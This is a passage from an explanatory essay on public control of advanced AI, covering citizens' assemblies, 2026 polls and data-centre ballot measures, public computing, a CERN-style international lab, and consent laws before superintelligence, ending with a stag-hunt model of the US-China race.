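| Deliberation on Colorado's law, October 2025 | 202 people nationally and 52 in Colorado | Stanford, using the law's proposals | Advisory; Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May 2026 |
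| European panel, November 2026 | About 150 EU citizens | European Commission | Advice to the Commission |

None of these results bound anyone. Even a public promise to follow an assembly's advice may not guarantee that the advice is followed. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' climate convention "without filter", but the next year he rejected three of the 149, and his government later weakened others. An AI developer could at least state beforehand which decision it was asking about and publish a reason for every recommendation it refused.

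The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, but it was mainly a meeting of governments and organisations. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to add deliberation by ordinary citizens. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the UN's approach could strengthen other countries' collective position but not counter American and Chinese dominance.

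### What have voters said?

Polls reach people who would never join an assembly. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The Future of Life Institute asked more directly about superhuman AI that year, and 64% of American adults said it should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for such limits, but Gallup's result also suggests that most Americans would accept slower progress.

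Polls are less useful for choosing between laws. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that demand for AI regulation has surged, but that polls indicate only broadly how people might judge particular proposals. Someone who supports "AI safety rules" may still oppose an audit that delays a medical model by four months.

On 3 November 2026, voters in towns and counties across ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. They favoured limits on data centres in 40 cases, approving 27 measures against them, including five complete and 12 partial bans, and defeating 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

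Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, but voters also opposed data centres in 31 of the 32 binding ones. McCauley (2026) reports in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that, including six earlier votes, voters had opposed data centres in 46 of the year's 47 measures by mid-November.

The votes against data centres are strong evidence of local opposition to them, but much weaker evidence of opposition to AGI. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters worried about electricity costs, local control and the rapid building of AI infrastructure. Mahoney (2026) adds pollution to the list in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. People could vote against a noisy data centre nearby even if they want AGI, or vote for one because it would bring in local taxes even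 if they fear AGI.

The places that voted were not typical either, since a town is more likely to hold such a vote if a company wants to build there and residents object. The measures regulate land, water and electricity, not what a model can do. According to Bonatesta, a new measure in Grove City, Ohio, requires voter approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres or exceeds set limits on electricity or water use. It would treat a data centre for streaming films the same as one for training AGI, and a developer could avoid it by building elsewhere.

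Most of these votes had legal force, but Americans could use them to block a building and were not asked about AGI. The participation experiments let people discuss how AI should behave, but none had legal force, so companies could ignore the results. A state ballot question on whether developers should need permission to train more powerful models would be a much better test of public opinion on AGI.

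Elections for office are harder to interpret. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's frontier AI bill, lost his congressional primary, but that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

### Public computing

Some proposals would give the public its own capacity to do AI research. Governments could buy computing power and let universities, small companies and charities apply to use it. Researchers could then study questions that companies have little reason to fund, and repeat companies' tests without company funding.

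Current public machines are too small to compete at the frontier. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, the machine would need about 530 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. Testing existing models or training smaller ones would take much less time.

Public computing mainly lets more people develop AI. It gives citizens no control over what OpenAI or Google builds, and much of the money goes to chipmakers. Seger and colleagues also warn that more computing power could help malicious users build or modify dangerous models. Operators could reduce that risk by reviewing applications and monitoring large jobs, but strict reviews would exclude some of the outsiders that public computing was supposed to help.

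### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a common model for a more ambitious option, an international AI laboratory. Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954. Its members contribute according to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Such a laboratory for AI could pursue advanced research without having to release products before its rivals.

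It would be far more expensive than CERN, which spends less than $2 billion a year. Anthropic alone has committed to pay more than 35 times that in a single year, mostly for computing. Governments could afford this together, but they would have to agree on who would pay and where to put the computers.

CERN can publish its discoveries because they rarely help anyone cause harm, but an AGI laboratory that published its models could give dangerous capabilities to everyone. Restricting access may not prevent this. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them about a week later.

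In their 2023 proposal for a "Multinational AGI Consortium", Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis accepted the need for secrecy. A single, highly secure laboratory would do the most advanced work, and the consortium's member countries would ban everyone else from doing it. This might end the race between companies, but it would give extraordinary power to the governments that controlled the laboratory.

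Governments have usually needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate with a tyrant. A government with AGI might need them much less. Sharing control between countries would help, but one vote per country would not give each person an equal say, and some votes would belong to unelected governments. The laboratory would also repeat the US Atomic Energy Commission's mistake if it both built AGI and judged whether it was safe. A separate inspectorate could judge its safety, and the rules could require several governments to approve each use of the most capable model.

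The danger of a state monopoly is a reason to put strong checks on a public AGI laboratory. It is not by itself an argument for private ones, because leaving AGI to companies also concentrates power. Partial public ownership is a less drastic option. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes that the public hold governing stakes in powerful AI companies, which would give citizens a share of the profits and some votes. But their government would then earn more when those companies did well, so it would have another reason to regulate them lightly.

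### Consent before superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. A legislature could enact such a ban and require its own vote to lift it.

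Oregon has had a similar law for nuclear power since 1980, when voters barred any new nuclear plant until the federal government had a permanent site for the waste and the state's voters had approved the plant. The state has not gained a nuclear plant since. Supporters can argue that the law kept a risky technology under public control, and opponents that it turned a requirement for consent into a ban by setting a condition the industry could not meet.

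A law on superintelligence would be harder to write, because legislators would have to define something that does not exist yet. A limit on computing power would be easier to write but could soon go out of date, like other simple thresholds. Legislators would also depend on developers for much of the evidence they need to decide whether to consent.

One country's consent would not bind developers in another. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They compare the race between the United States and China to a "stag hunt", in which each side would prefer to cooperate but fears that the other won't.

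Suppose each of two countries gains 10 points if both slow down, 6 if it races, whatever the other does, and 0 if it slows down alone. Each should then slow down if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do so. Landemore and Tang argue that independent inspection and a witness trusted by all sides could provide that confidence, and that the assembly could be the witness.

Whether their proposal would work depends on how much a country gains by getting ahead. When racing against a country that has slowed down is worth 6 points, an assembly that raised each side's confidence from 50% to 70% would be enough to produce a slowdown. If it were worth 12 points instead, the assembly would make no difference, because each country would do better by racing whatever the other did.
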